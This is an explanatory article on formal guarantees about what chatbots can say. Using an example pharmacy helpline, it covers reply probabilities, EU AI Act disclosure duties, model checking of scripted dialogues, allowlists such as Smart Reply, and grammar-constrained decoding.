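# Formal guarantees on what chatbots can say

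## What it means to guarantee a chatbot's outputs

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Companies and public bodies use chatbots to take bookings, handle complaints and give information about health or money, and in some of these settings a single bad reply can hurt someone or break a law. A formal guarantee is a statement about how a chatbot behaves, backed by a mathematical or statistical argument. The methods for establishing such guarantees come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware, software and network protocols, and researchers have only recently applied them to neural networks. What these methods can guarantee depends largely on how the chatbot produces its replies.

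A pharmacy's website might have a medicines helpline, a chatbot that answers questions about ordering, storing and using medicines. Suppose its owner sets two rules. Rule A requires the helpline to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, and rule B forbids it from ever stating a dose. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) includes related cases among its examples of why chatbots need guarantees. In one, a user wants to know whether a human is typing, and in another, a user asks about taking painkillers with a glass of wine.

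### Three ways to produce a reply

In a scripted chatbot, people write every reply and every transition between replies in advance. When the user presses a button or enters a keyword, the program moves to the next point in the script and sends the message stored there. The output set, meaning all the replies the system can give, is a list that one person could read in an afternoon.

An intent-based chatbot adds a learned component on the input side. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) describes the steps. A classifier trained on example sentences assigns the user's message to an intent, one of a fixed list of things a user may want, and extracts details such as the name of a medicine. A decision component, which developers typically hard-code, then chooses the response, and a last component delivers it. The developer still designs the replies, but they need not be fixed sentences.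 In Rasa, a widely used toolkit for such chatbots, a developer can define an action as a string or as Python code, and code that fetches a number from a database could send a dose that nobody typed.

A learned model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Gemini, generates each reply instead of choosing it from a list. It is a neural network that takes in the conversation so far as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The loop stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

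### The probability of a whole reply

Because a learned model builds its reply one token at a time, the probability of the whole reply is a product. Write *x* for the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts to reply, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reply, the last of them being the end marker. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

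*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) both base their proofs on this formula. The version in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) has a separate factor for the end marker, a reminder that "Take two" and "Take two tablets" are different replies with different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Take" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, "two" a probability of 0.1 after it, then "tablets" 0.6 and the end marker 0.3. The reply has probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00036, or about one in 2,800.

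Almost no text has probability zero under this scheme, and the reason lies in the network's last step. The network computes a score *z* for each token, and the softmax function, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes, converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}.$$

The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token gets a positive probability at every step. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any string of tokens within the length limit is a possible reply, including one that recommends any dose of any medicine. Training can lower the probability of "Take two tablets" to one in a billion, but not to zero. Nazeri and colleagues likewise write that the chance of a harmful output is "rarely exactly zero" in models that have gone through safety training.

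Some tokens can still end up with probability zero, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can turn a tiny probability into zero. More important, many deployed systems do not sample from the full list of tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes top-k sampling as keeping the *k* most likely words and giving every other word probability zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines top-p, or nucleus, sampling as keeping the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Developers adopted these methods to avoid unnatural text, and they remove unlikely tokens, which are not necessarily the forbidden ones. When a user asks how many tablets to take, a numeral may be the most likely next word even if a rule forbids it. With *k* = 1, the software always takes the top token, so the reply to a given prompt is fixed (ties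 aside), but nobody has approved that reply. Constrained decoding enforces a rule by giving probability zero to tokens that would lead outside an allowed set.

The quantity of interest for rule B is then the total probability of all replies that state a dose:

$$P(\text{breach} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{states a dose}} P(y \mid x).$$

No computer can evaluate this sum term by term, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. The sum also depends on how the software samples, including the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues drew replies from one model to one prompt and observed no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound computed for temperature 1, the setting in Wadhwa and colleagues' formula, does not apply to a helpline that runs at 0.7.

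### The disclosure duty in European law

Rule A has a legal counterpart in Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page). It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or runs it under their own name. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some systems that the law authorises for use against crime. Under Article 50(5), people must receive this information no later than their first interaction with the system.

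The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The grace period until 2 December 2026 covers only a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 50(1).

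The part of rule A about users who ask comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), not from Article 50(1) itself. The Commission expects providers to ensure disclosure whenever someone asks the system what it is, and considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as health advice. It also excludes "rule-based quick message answers" from the definition of an AI system. Article 50(1) may therefore not require disclosure for a simple scripted helpline, but it probably does for an intent-based one, which uses a learned classifier.

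### Specifications, oracles and verdicts

To prove that the helpline obeys its rules, someone must first write them as a specification, a precise statement of which replies or conversations are allowed. An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a given reply satisfies the specification. Nazeri and colleagues name a blacklist of tokens, a trained classifier and human moderators as possible oracles. Wadhwa and colleagues accept any deterministic procedure that reads only the complete reply. A second language model can therefore act as the judge if its operator runs it deterministically.

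Writing an oracle for Rule B is harder than it looks. A search for a number followed by "mg" catches "500 mg" but misses "two tablets", "one more than the label says" and "the same as last time". A proof built on that oracle covers only whether an output contains a number followed by "mg". Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to fix some decidable test, and the guarantee holds relative to that test.

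Rule A raises a different difficulty, because no oracle can apply it from the reply alone. "Our opening hours are nine to five" is a fine reply to a question about opening hours, but it breaches rule A if the user asked "Am I speaking with a person?". *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) handles such cases by defining each constraint on the input and the output together. The alternative is to fix one prompt that plainly asks whether the user is speaking with a person, so that rule A becomes a test of the reply. The owner must still decide which words count as disclosure. The Commission considers neither a generic reference to an "assistant" nor a technical remark that the system uses LLMs (large language models) sufficient on its own, so an oracle that accepts either would certify replies that fall short of the guidelines.

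The two rules also differ in when a breach becomes final. Once a reply has stated a dose, nothing later in the reply can undo the breach, so a checker can reject the reply before it is finished. Nazeri and colleagues require this property of a safety specification: if a partial reply is harmful, every continuation of it must be harmful too. A checker for rule A has to wait until the reply ends, because a disclosure that is missing so far may still come in the next sentence.

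A bound or verdict is sound if it is never wrong relative to its stated assumptions. A verification method is complete if it always produces a proof when the property holds and a counterexample when it fails. Casadio and colleagues divide the existing tools for neural networks into complete verifiers, which return yes or no, and incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". A tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, yet researchers still treat a wrong answer as far worse than a missing one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual contest for such tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for an "unknown" and deducts 150 for an incorrect result.

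### Sorting guarantees

The guarantees that researchers offer differ in which prompts they cover, whether they apply to one reply or a whole conversation, and how strong they are. The table gives four statements that the helpline's owner might hope to make, with invented figures.

| Statement about the helpline | Prompts covered | Extent | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path through the script contains a dose | Every prompt | Whole conversation | Absolute |
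| After "How many can I take?", the chance of a dose is between 1% and 3% | One prompt | One reply | Sound bound on a probability |
| With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 200 questions like those in last year's log draw out a dose | A distribution of prompts | One reply | Statistical |
| With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 50 conversations with simulated users break rule A | A distribution of users | Whole conversation | Statistical |

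A guarantee for one prompt covers only that exact text. "Are you a Robot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" are two different prompts, and Casadio and colleagues stress that the same question can be phrased in a nearly infinite number of ways. A guarantee over a distribution covers the phrasings that users actually send, provided that the distribution matches the users, but it applies only to the average. *Chance-Constrained Inference* criticises existing methods because lowering the average risk guarantees nothing for an individual input. If one question in a thousand leads the chatbot to give a dose half the time and the rest never do, the average risk is 0.05%, but the person who asks that question faces a 50% risk.

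Only a guarantee that covers every prompt closes this gap. Model checking, which automatically explores every state a program can get into, can provide one for a scripted chatbot. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is a proof about every point in a region of the mathematical space in which the network represents sentences. Such a proof is weaker than it sounds because, as Casadio and colleagues point out, usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region correspond to valid sentences.

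Guarantees need to consider whole conversations as well as single replies because harmless messages can add up to a harmful exchange. Gatti and colleagues work with a chatbot that helps users lay out a factory floor, where whether a request to place a robot is safe depends on what is already there. On the helpline, an oracle that looks for milligrams might allow "each tablet contains 200 mg" as product information and miss "most adults take two at a time", but together the two messages give a full dose. Small risks also accumulate. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking rule B, a conversation of twenty replies would have about a 2% chance of breaking it. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, since each becomes part of the next prompt, and a user who keeps pressing may have a much higher chance of getting a reply that breaks the rule.

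An absolute guarantee of rule B is impossible for a learned model under ordinary sampling, because every dose has positive probability. A guarantee can only limit how large the probability of a breach is. If the limit is a sound bound, the true value is certain to lie within it. A statistical statement is based on a sample and can be wrong, but its confidence level limits how often. With the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, 1,000 sampled replies without a breach support the claim, at 99% confidence, that the chance of a breach is below about 0.53%. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, at most one interval in a hundred would miss the true value. Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two kinds of guarantee by computing sound bounds for each prompt in a sample, then using those bounds to make a statistical statement about the distribution the prompts came from.

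It also matters whether the guarantee covers the model alone or the whole service around it. A filter that deletes doses from outgoing messages may support a good guarantee for the pharmacy's website. Wadhwa and colleagues instead verify the model on its own, because anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the filter. The owner of a helpline that runs only on the pharmacy's servers can reasonably prefer a guarantee for the whole service.

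### Allowed replies and right replies

A reply can meet a specification without being correct or useful, because most specifications don't cover the facts or what the user needed. A helpline that answers every message with "I am an automated service. Please ask your pharmacist." is certain to obey rules A and B, but it is nearly useless. A helpline that wrongly tells a user that wine is fine with a particular painkiller also breaks neither rule, since it states no dose and doesn't hide what it is.

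Some researchers do seek guarantees about correctness. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) divides an answer into parts, such as sentences or reasoning steps, and aims at guarantees about the incorrectness of the whole answer and of its opening portions. The oracle here must have the right answers available, which is a much more demanding requirement than a test for doses.

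Rule A falls between the two. It is a rule about what is allowed, but whether the helpline obeys it depends on whether the system has recognised the question. Casadio and colleagues conclude that, in theory, disclosure laws would require the component that identifies such questions to be 100% accurate. A pharmacist can guarantee that an intent-based helpline obeys rule B by reading every fixed reply and removing the doses. But if the classifier mistakes "Am i texting to a real human?" for a question about opening hours, the helpline sends an approved reply and still breaks rule A.

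## Proofs about scripted chatbots

Reading a scripted helpline's replies is enough to check rule B, but rule A also depends on what the user has just asked. Checking rule A requires a description of the script that a program can search from beginning to end.

### A script as a state machine

Chatbot platforms already store their scripts in something close to this form. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) describes the elements they share: intents, actions that fulfil them, flows (the scenarios a conversation can follow), entities (the types of data a user may supply) and parameters (the variables that store this data, which Rasa calls slots). In *A New Approach for Creating Chatbots*, Vovk and Polupan (2025) use the theory of finite automata to represent a chatbot as a state diagram. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves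 between them in response to inputs.

In mathematical terms, a script has a finite set *S* of dialogue states, a start state *s*₀ and a finite set *I* of inputs that it can tell apart, such as buttons or keywords. A transition function δ gives the next state, δ(*s*, *i*), for each state *s* and input *i*. Each state also has a reply template ρ, a sentence that may contain slots. If *v* stands for the current contents of the slots, the output set is

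$$O = \{\rho(s, v) \mid (s, v) \text{ is reachable from } (s_0, v_0)\}.$$

A pair (*s*, *v*) is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it. *O* does not include replies that are in the program's files but that no conversation can trigger.

The pharmacy's helpline might have these five states:

| State | Reply on entering the state | Where the user's next message leads |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | "Is your question about an order or a medicine?" | "order" to Order; "medicine" to Medicine; "are you human?" to Disclosure; anything else back to Menu |
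| Order | "Please type your order number." | a valid order number to Status; anything else back to Order |
| Status | "Your order is {status}." | "are you human?" to Disclosure; anything else to Menu |
| Medicine | "Please read the leaflet or ask our pharmacist." | "are you human?" to Disclosure; anything else to Menu |
| Disclosure | "You are chatting with a computer program." | "are you human?" back to Disclosure; anything else to Menu |

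The status slot has three possible values: "being packed", "on its way" and "ready to collect". Order begins a sub-dialogue in which the program waits for one piece of information, and the programmer didn't expect users to type anything else.

### The rules in temporal logic

Clarke and Emerson, and Queille and Sifakis, introduced model checking in the early 1980s. The user of a model checker supplies a finite-state model of the system and writes the desired properties in a temporal logic, which has symbols for ideas such as "always" and "eventually" (*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, 2024). For a property that must hold at every moment, the simplest method is to start from the initial state, add every state that one more input can reach, and repeat until no new states appear. If all the states satisfy the property, the search proves that it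 holds. If any state violates it, the checker produces a counterexample, which includes a trace that leads to the undesired situation (Grobelna, Gajewski and Karatkevich, *A Systematic Review on the Applications of Uppaal*, 2025).

Three basic statements are enough for the helpline. After each reply, *dose* is true if the reply states a dose, *asked* is true if the user asked in their last message whether the helpline is human, and *disclosed* is true if the reply tells the user they are chatting with a program. The logical symbols combine these statements. The middle column gives the notation of UPPAAL, a widely used model checker.

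| Symbol | In UPPAAL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬*p* | `not p` | *p* is false |
| *p* → *q* | `p imply q` | if *p* is true, *q* is true too |
| **AG** *p* | `A[] p` | on every path from here, *p* is true now and at every later point |
| **AF** *p* | `A<> p` | on every path from here, *p* is true now or at some later point |
| **EF** *p* | `E<> p` | on at least one path from here, *p* is true now or at some later point |

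Each of the last three symbols has two parts. **A** and **E** stand for "all paths" and "there exists a path", while **G** ("globally") and **F** ("in the future") refer to points along a path. Some authors write □ for **G** and ◇ for **F**. A path is one way the conversation could go, and since nobody controls what users type, both of the helpline's rules need **A**:

$$\text{Rule B:}\quad \mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\text{dose} \qquad\qquad \text{Rule A:}\quad \mathbf{AG}\,(\text{asked} \rightarrow \text{disclosed})$$

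### Checking the helpline

For rule B, the search starts at Menu. One message can take the user to Order, Medicine or Disclosure, and a second can take them from Order to Status. No transition leads anywhere else, so the search stops with five states. Four of them have a fixed reply, and Status has three possible ones, which gives an output set of seven replies:

- "Is your question about an order or a medicine?"
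- "Please type your order number."
- "Your order is being packed."
- "Your order is on its way."
- "Your order is ready to collect."
- "Please read the leaflet or ask our pharmacist."
- "You are chatting with a computer program."

None of the replies gives a dose, so rule B holds. Users can return to the menu as often as they like, so there are infinitely many possible conversations, but every conversation stays within these five states. The chatbot also can't spread a dose over several messages, because none of the replies contains a quantity of medicine.

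This proof assumes that the status slot always has one of its three listed values. If staff can type free text into the order record, someone may enter "ready, take two a day", and the helpline will send it.

For rule A, the model also has to record whether the user's last message was the question "are you human?". Five dialogue states and a yes-or-no record make ten combinations, of which six are reachable. Order is the only dialogue state that the search reaches both with and without the question, and Order combined with *asked* breaks the rule. In the two-message counterexample, the user types "order", and the helpline asks for the order number. The user then types "are you human?", and the helpline asks for the order number again.

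Whether the script passes depends on the exact formula. The owner might think it too strict to require an immediate answer, and require only that a disclosure comes eventually, **AG**(asked → **AF** disclosed). The script fails this version as well, because a user who never types a valid order number stays in Order forever. A still weaker version, **AG**(asked → **EF** disclosed), requires only that a disclosure remains possible. The script passes this one because the user could enter a valid order number and then ask again, but a user who has no order number would never get an answer. Only the version that requires an immediate answer matches the European Commission's expectation that a system discloses what it is whenever someone asks.

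To repair the script, the owner can add a transition from Order to Disclosure for the question "are you human?". A second search finds five reachable combinations, all of which satisfy rule A. But the user returns to the menu after the disclosure and loses their place. To bring them back to the order question, the program has to store where they came from, and the model has to include this stored position in its states.

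Additions like this make models grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no slots give more than a million combinations for each dialogue state. *Towards Bridging the Gap* describes symbolic model checking as a response to this growth. The checker represents whole sets of states with decision diagrams or logical formulas instead of storing each state separately.

### Comparison with testing

A tester who starts the chat by typing "are you human?" gets a correct disclosure. The fault appears only if the tester chooses "order" first, and current test generators are poor at finding such faults. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) reviews tools such as Botium, Charm and CTG and finds that they cannot explore multi-step conversations and mostly test a single request and response.

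Botium's documentation describes a crawler that seems to go further by simulating clicks on all the quick responses a chatbot offers and following every path. This comes close to exhaustive exploration, and it has the advantage of running on the real chatbot instead of a model. It would still miss the helpline's fault if users type "are you human?" instead of clicking a button, because the crawler finds its paths by analysing the options on offer.

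### The UPPAAL hotel-booking study

Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, applied model checking to chatbots whose next step depends on the context of the conversation. They argue that such a chatbot has too many branches for tests to cover, and that a model checker can find design flaws early enough that developers don't have to rebuild the whole flow.

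They used UPPAAL, a tool from Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark, first released in 1995. According to a tutorial by Behrmann, David and Larsen, UPPAAL verifies networks of timed automata, which are automata with clocks. These can also have variables, user-defined functions and channels that synchronise one automaton with another. This format suits conversations well because one automaton can represent the user and another the chatbot, with a channel that makes them take a step together whenever a message passes between them. A clock can track when a session expires, for example after ten minutes.

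Silva and colleagues' strategy consists of a set of templates and a mapping from chatbot elements to UPPAAL elements. On the pharmacy's helpline, for example, a dialogue state could become a location in the chatbot's automaton, a user's message could become a signal on a channel, and a slot could become a variable. A developer would then write the requirements as queries and run the checker.

Gatti and colleagues used a chatbot for booking hotel rooms as their test case. They considered the sequence of messages and the functional requirements of the flow together, to catch flaws that make a design incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. An incomplete design might, for example, have no next step for a guest who changes the dates. The query `A[] not deadlock` would find this fault if it halted the whole model. A functional requirement might be that the chatbot never confirms a room before it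 has the arrival date, which a developer could write as `A[] (confirmed imply has_date)`.

Silva and colleagues invited a few chatbot developers with different levels of expertise to evaluate the strategy. The developers found it a great help in prototyping and designing conversations, and said it also helped them refine requirements and revealed branching logic they could reuse in the implementation. Gatti and colleagues describe the learning curve as acceptable. This feedback suggests that chatbot developers can learn to use a model checker, but it does not show how many faults the method catches or how it compares with careful testing.

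Developers build the model during design, so a proof about it applies to the finished chatbot only if the program follows the model. If a programmer later adds a shortcut from Medicine to a new state with dosing advice, the proof of rule B no longer applies to the chatbot, and nobody will notice unless someone updates the model and runs the checker again. Generating the model automatically from the chatbot's files would reduce this risk.

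Chatbots are a rare application of UPPAAL. Grobelna and colleagues reviewed 188 studies from 2022 and 2023 that used the tool and listed every application area with at least two publications. Railways and cybersecurity each account for 9% of the studies, while chatbots are not listed as a separate area. The closest area is probably "user journeys" (models of how people interact with a service), which accounts for 1%.

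### Other formal work on dialogue

Researchers verified dialogues between software agents before they turned to chatbots. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out that classical agents had explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, or explicit rules for moving from one state to the next. Researchers could therefore prove that agents took turns correctly, stayed consistent and followed the rules of a dialogue game, a protocol that defines which moves are legal at each point. Large language models have no explicit record of their commitments, so nothing ensures that a model that has followed a protocol so far will follow it in the next turn. Nieves and colleagues propose describing each turn as a formal move, such as opening a topic or asserting a claim, that updates a dialogue state. A checker could then determine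 whether all possible continuations satisfy the desired constraints. They acknowledge that reliably translating a language model's noisy output into such moves is an open problem.

*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) applies model checking to debates and describes a more expressive logic, alternating-time temporal logic. This logic can express that a group of agents has a joint strategy to enforce a property whatever the other agents do. A helpline with a finished script has no choices to make, so the logic offers its owner no advantage over **AG**. It could help before the script is finished, when the owner wants to know whether any script could meet every requirement against an uncooperative user.

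Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, instead derive their model of therapy sessions from recorded conversations. The model has one automaton for the therapist and one for the patient. The states are phases of the session, and the transitions are dialogue acts, such as asking or informing. Each transition's probability is its relative frequency in a collection of counselling dialogues, and a separate variable tracks how pleasant or unpleasant the patient's emotional state is.

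The researchers then used UPPAAL SMC, a version of the tool for statistical model checking. It estimates how often a property holds by running many random simulations, so its results are not proofs. They compared three strategies for choosing the therapist's next act: at random, by the frequencies in the data, or by the largest expected improvement in the patient's mood. One requirement was that the session ends with the patient in a sufficiently positive state. The estimated probability of meeting it was 20% to 29% with the mood-improving strategy, 17% to 26% with random choice and 10% to 19% with the frequencies from the data.

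Dettori and colleagues conclude that the mood-improving strategy did best on all three of their requirements. However, its interval overlaps with the interval for random choice on each one, so its advantage over choosing at random is uncertain. The results also describe a model of counselling sessions rather than a deployed chatbot. In the design the researchers envisage, a language model would receive the recommended act in its prompt and write the actual words, which the analysis of the automata does not constrain.

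### Replies that repeat the user's words

Some scripted chatbots have no fixed list of replies. Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. People wrote every rule it followed, but it built many of its replies from parts of the user's sentence. One rule looked for a sentence containing "you", then some other words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program inserted "hate" into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

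The same thing can happen on the helpline. Suppose the owner wants Order to sound friendlier and changes its response to an invalid number to "I can't find an order called {input}." A user who types "take eight tablets" receives the reply "I can't find an order called take eight tablets." In general, if a template puts fixed text *a* before the user's message *u* and fixed text *b* after it, its output set is

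$$\{\,a\,u\,b \mid u \text{ is any message the user can type}\,\}.$$

Every dose appears in some possible message, so this template can produce every dose. Limiting messages to 200 characters would make the set of possible messages finite, but with 100 different characters it would still have about 10⁴⁰⁰ members.

A model checker can easily miss this problem. UPPAAL models store data as integers and structured types, so the modeller has to replace free text with something simpler. If the model treats {input} as a fixed label, the list of reachable replies contains the harmless string "I can't find an order called {input}.", and the checker reports that rule B holds even though the program can break it. A sound model has to allow an unrestricted slot to contain anything, in which case the checker reports a breach. The owner can then remove the slot or restrict it, for example by repeating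 the user's text only when it is exactly six digits.

An echoed dose often does little harm, because users only see what they typed. The danger is greater if the template sounds like a confirmation. "You are taking eight tablets, thank you" may look like approval from the pharmacy. A stored message may also reach someone else, such as a relative who shares the account.

### Scripts behind a learned classifier

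An intent-based chatbot's classifier assigns an intent *c*(*u*) to each message *u*, and the chatbot then moves from state *s* to state δ(*s*, *c*(*u*)). A model checker can treat the intents as the inputs and explore every possible sequence of them. This is enough to prove rule B if the replies are fixed sentences or have restricted slots, because the classifier can only choose among the transitions in the script, however inaccurate it is, and the search has covered them all.

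For rule A, the same method proves less than it seems to, because *asked* in the model now means that the classifier has returned the intent "asks whether this is a human", not that the user has asked. If the classifier recognises 98% of such questions, about one in fifty still gets an answer to something else, even though the script has passed the check. Keyword matching has a similar gap, since a script that looks for "human" misses "is this a real person?". But the owner of a keyword-based script can state exactly which messages count as the question, while a learned classifier has no such list.

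The modeller could include the classifier's mistakes by allowing it to return any intent for any message. The checker would then find a counterexample to rule A, in which a user asks the question and the classifier labels it a request about an order. This verdict is sound, but it would be the same for an excellent classifier and a useless one. The modeller could instead give each mistake a probability, as Dettori and colleagues do for dialogue acts. This would give an estimate of how often rule A fails, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the measured error rates. A proof about the classifier itself requires different methods, which analyse how a neural network responds to reworded questions.

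Learning can also affect the transitions. In Rasa, as Gatti and colleagues describe it, developers write example conversation paths, called stories, along with stricter rules, and the system uses both to train components called policies. A policy can score every possible next action, and Rasa carries out the highest-ranked policy's best-scoring action. This may be an action that no story contains at that point, so a proof based only on the stories that the chatbot never confirms a room before it knows the date may fail.

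Even then, the owner can still prove Rule B by ignoring the order of the conversation and checking every reply in the chatbot's files, including those that no story leads to. If none of them can state a dose, the chatbot cannot give one, whatever the classifier or a policy chooses. The owner may have to remove some replies that no user would have seen, and must separately examine any action that runs Python code.

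## Learned models restricted to approved outputs

Checking every stored reply proves rule B for an intent-based helpline because the program can't send anything else. The same argument works for a learned model if the surrounding software restricts it to an approved set of replies. The network still computes a probability for every token, but the software uses those probabilities only to choose among approved replies.

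### Smart Reply

Google used this idea in an email product years before ChatGPT. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of the app Inbox by Gmail that offered three short replies to an incoming email, which the user could choose from with one tap. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network that also computes the probability of each next token. The researchers trained it on real emails and their replies, and found that a likely reply is not always one Google would want to suggest. People write "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Restricting the vocabulary would remove profanity and misspellings, but not every phrasing of an offensive remark. The researchers therefore built a fixed set of responses and made the network choose from it.

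They started with the most frequent sentences in users' emails, anonymised, which gave a few million candidates. A parser reduced variants such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" to a common form. The team then defined 100 clusters of meaning by hand, with three to five example sentences each, and an algorithm spread the cluster labels through a graph that linked sentences with similar wording. Further rounds produced up to five times as many clusters. Finally, human raters judged whether the top sentences in each cluster belonged there.

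For that last check, the question Kannan and colleagues report asking raters was about meaning, though they call the result a set of high-quality responses. A rater who confirms that "Leave me alone" belongs in a cluster of refusals has not approved it as a suggestion. To prove rule B, a pharmacy would have to ask its raters whether each sentence states a dose.

Calculating the probability of every reply in the set would have taken too long for a service that processed hundreds of millions of messages a day, so the researchers arranged the set as a trie, a tree in which each branch adds a token and each complete path spells out a reply. "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do Wednesday" share a path until the last word. A beam search moved through the tree from left to right, keeping only the *b* most probable openings at each step and discarding any that were not in the trie. With *b* = 16, it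 found the same best reply as exhaustive scoring for 93% of messages, and with *b* = 128 for 99%. When it missed the best reply, it still returned another from the set.

Smart Reply used a separate network to decide whether to suggest replies, filtering out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. It made suggestions for about 11% of messages. Kannan and colleagues report that Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from mobile devices. It produced 12,900 different suggestions a day, and users chose 31.9% of these at least once, so a list of five or ten canned replies would have been far too short. Even a large list leaves gaps, since more than 40% of the replies in a sample of 10 million short ones occurred only once. The VALID method avoids a fixed list by judging a general model's replies against a model trained only on in-domain text.

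### An editable allowlist

Google offers a similar feature to companies whose staff chat with customers. According to Google Cloud's *Smart Reply* documentation, a company trains a model on at least 30,000 of its own conversations, and the system creates an allowlist of all the replies it can suggest to a human agent. The company can export the list as a spreadsheet, edit it and load it back. If a pharmacist deleted every row that states a dose, rule B would hold for every suggestion, whatever the customer typed, but the agent could still type a dose themselves.

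Google Cloud advises companies editing the list to correct only spelling and grammar, because the model becomes less likely to suggest a message the further its meaning moves from the original. The model also suggests newly written messages less often. A pharmacist who replaces "Take two now" with "Please ask our pharmacist" has certainly removed a dose, but the model may not suggest the new sentence when an agent needs it.

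The company can measure part of this drawback with two figures. Coverage is the share of agents' real messages in a test set that are on the allowlist. Recall is the share of the same messages that are both on the list and among the model's top three suggestions. High coverage with low recall would mean that the list contains the right replies but the model often fails to pick them.

### Masking tokens

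A list is impractical for replies that contain an order number or a date, but an automaton can describe them compactly. Each input is now a token of the reply instead of a user's message, and the automaton has accepting states, where the reply may end. An automaton that accepts "Order", six digits and "is on its way" covers a million replies. A context-free grammar can also describe nesting of any depth, such as brackets that must close in the right order. Developers use grammars for program code and for JSON, a format in which programs exchange data.

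Let *L* be the set of allowed replies, each with its end marker. For any unfinished text *u*, *C*(*u*) is the set of tokens that keep an allowed reply within reach. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the definition, with *V* for the vocabulary:

$$C(u) = \{\,v \in V \mid \text{there is a continuation } w \text{ such that } uvw \in L\,\}.$$

The software generates a reply as follows:

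1. Start with an empty text *u*.
2. Run the network to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Set the probability of every token outside *C*(*u*) to zero, and divide the others by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw a token and append it to *u*.
5. If the token is the end marker, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

We can prove by induction that every completed reply is in *L*, by showing that *u* is always the beginning of some allowed reply. This is true at the start as long as *L* is not empty, because an empty text is the beginning of every reply. Suppose it is true for an unfinished text *u*. Then some allowed reply continues *u*, so *C*(*u*) contains at least that reply's next token, and softmax gives this token a positive probability. Whichever token *v* the software draws from *C*(*u*), *uv* is by definition also the beginning of an allowed reply. The end marker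 can only be the last token of a reply, so once the software draws it, *uv* must be a whole allowed reply.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or the prompt, so it holds even if the network is untrained, and however a user tries to get a dose out of the helpline. But the guarantee is only as good as *L*, and a grammar can miss the same phrasings of a dose that an oracle can.

The proof also requires the software to check that each token leaves a way to complete the reply within the rules. Suppose every reply must end with "Ask our pharmacist" and contain at most 20 tokens. A checker that looks only for rules already broken will allow 19 tokens about opening hours, leaving too few for the required ending. The software can also be left with no permitted token if it applies top-k sampling before the mask, because the *k* tokens it keeps may all be forbidden.

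Even with a correct mask, the proof covers only replies that reach their end marker. A model can keep opening brackets, each one allowed, until it hits the length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, measured this with function calls, which are structured requests from a language model to other software. With a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid output in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the format and settings. The researchers then used a stricter mask that works backwards from the accepting states to find which states can still reach the end in the remaining tokens, and blocks every token that leads to any other state. All outputs were then valid, and generation took 10% longer than without constraints, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking.

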